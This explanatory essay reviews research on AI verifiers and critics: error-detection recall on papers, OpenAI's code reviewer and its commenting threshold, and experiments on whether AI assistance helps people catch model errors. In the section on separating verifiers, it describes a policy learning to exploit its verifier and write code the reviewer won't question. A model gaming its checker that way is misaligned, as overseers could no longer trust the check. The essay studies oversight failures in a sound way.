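In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested language models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. The others scored close to zero.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report very different results. The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, and couldn't afford to have people check them all. A typical paper might claim that it used census data and a particular kind of regression, and that a policy had an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. An automatic verifier should be able to check each of those claims.

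They first drew up CRED, a codebook of errors that such papers can contain, and then measured recall for 80 verifier configurations. The first reasoning models, released eighteen months before the study, had a recall of about 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The cheapest way to get 50% recall cost about one-ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

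The 99% figure comes from papers with one error each. Recall fell when a paper had more than one, which is worrying because a badly made paper is likely to have several. The codebook also limits what the figure covers, since finding or missing a kind of error that isn't in it doesn't affect a verifier's score.

The 99% recall figure also doesn't measure how many false reports a reader would have to deal with. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with an expert judging the findings, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. A verifier can raise its recall by reporting more suspicions, so recall and precision should come from the same model with the same settings. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

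Results also depend heavily on the task. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI peer reviewers on 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system, which used a model with 8 billion parameters, mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Systems built on a model with 397 billion parameters mentioned it in 15% to 21%. These systems were writing general reviews, while the Zurich verifiers were built to look for errors. In some cases ProReviewer recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. If a critic misses errors, developers should therefore check its reasoning before concluding that it can't detect them.

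### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT for everyday software work. It reviews pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers propose for a shared codebase. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole repository and run code. In tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. Further training for code review improved the results.

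The team wants a comment to be worth more to the programmer than it costs. With $p$ as the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value is

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

The first term is the benefit of avoiding the bug. The programmer pays the cost of checking the comment whether or not it is correct, and a false alarm does extra damage. Rearranging the formula shows how confident the reviewer has to be before it comments:

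$$p > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. With these made-up costs, the thresholds are:

| Problem | Time saved if the comment is correct | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a private notebook | 2 minutes | Never worth a comment |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 21% |
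| Serious security hole | 1,000 minutes | 1.5% |

A single confidence cutoff for all comments would therefore be a mistake. The calculation also needs calibrated confidence scores, which the Zurich verifiers didn't have.

The formula by itself doesn't favour precision over recall. For the security hole, it supports posting a comment even when the comment is almost certainly wrong. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for the sake of precision because they think false alarms do more harm than wasting a few minutes. Programmers stop using a noisy reviewer, and then it catches nothing. Users can change the balance through written instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

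In use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. The 52.7% is a useful measure of whether people find the comments worth acting on, but it isn't the reviewer's precision, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. It also doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed.

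Measuring precision directly was hard. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but they struggled to assess code they hadn't written and didn't maintain. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. The team therefore wanted evidence from daily use as well as from fixed tests.

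### Why the training verifier should be a separate model

OpenAI also uses automatic checks when it trains models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues advise against giving programmers the same verifier. A training verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that causes false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task. A reviewer for programmers often has to guess what the author intended, and programmers stop trusting it if it guesses wrong too often.

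Sharing one verifier carries another risk. A policy that trains hard against it may learn to write whatever the verifier scores highly, for example overly cautious or stylised code, which would make the verifier less useful as an independent check on the policy's work. In training, it makes sense for the verifier to catch as many mistakes as possible, because a policy can learn to exploit any error the verifier predictably misses. But a verifier that predictably rejects good code would also teach the policy to avoid writing it.

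OpenAI's separation is incomplete because the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model doing different tasks, so the reviewer might overlook the errors that the generator makes. To check for this, the team took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the current reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. It consistently caught more of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Its recall on Codex's code also fell more sharply when it was given less computation.

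Programmers' reactions also suggest that the reviewer does slightly worse on Codex's code. They changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Neither comparison can show whether the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find or the reviewer tends to miss the same bugs as Codex. The recall test also probably overstates the reviewer's performance, since it leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer also missed. Running a reviewer from another developer on the same code would be a better check for shared weaknesses.

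Trębacz also warns that a model could learn to write code that its reviewer won't question. This may be harder to notice because some people have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. So far, OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer is preventing mistakes.

### Do critics help people judge?

The best results come from studies in which people used critiques to look for flaws. Critiques helped Saunders and colleagues' labelers catch more flaws, and raters preferred the reviews contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help over those they wrote without it 60.4% of the time. But McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own. Their finished reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mostly helped by removing false alarms.

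*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a serious drawback in other kinds of assistance. The study, led by Sampura Research with coauthors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The questions included whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and the study used the most common answer.

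Some participants saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and each with a short justification. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table separates questions that the model got right on its own from those it got wrong:

| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
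|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse at catching Sonnet's mistakes, which is the reason for having them there. Even when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its three answers was right, participants who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they must have found the wrong answer itself more convincing.

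Overall accuracy can become more misleading as models improve. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so people's gains on those questions nearly cancelled out their losses on the rest. If a model were right 90% of the time and assistance changed people's accuracy by the same amounts, overall accuracy would rise by about 5 points, even though people would still miss more of the model's errors than they would without help.

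Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. They also tested suggested answers, not critiques. A suggested answer mostly encourages people to agree, while a critique that quotes a line of code and explains what is wrong with it gives them something specific to check.

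But CriticGPT's results don't rule out the same problem. Every program in that comparison contained a known bug, and the published preference rates don't separate the cases where CriticGPT found it from those where it didn't. A contractor who receives four plausible comments may stop looking for a fifth problem. In an experiment by Brodeur, teams checked whether social science results could be reproduced. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and the assisted teams found fewer major errors. This is weak evidence about a trained critic because the teams used general-purpose models, but their task was much closer to real reviewing than answering survey questions is.

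Before giving a critic to reviewers, a developer should test it by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. The test should include correct answers, errors the critic catches and errors it misses, and the developer should report results for each separately. If people with the critic overlook more of the errors it misses than people without it, the developer can ask them to record their own judgment before seeing the critique, or show them the critic's evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion.
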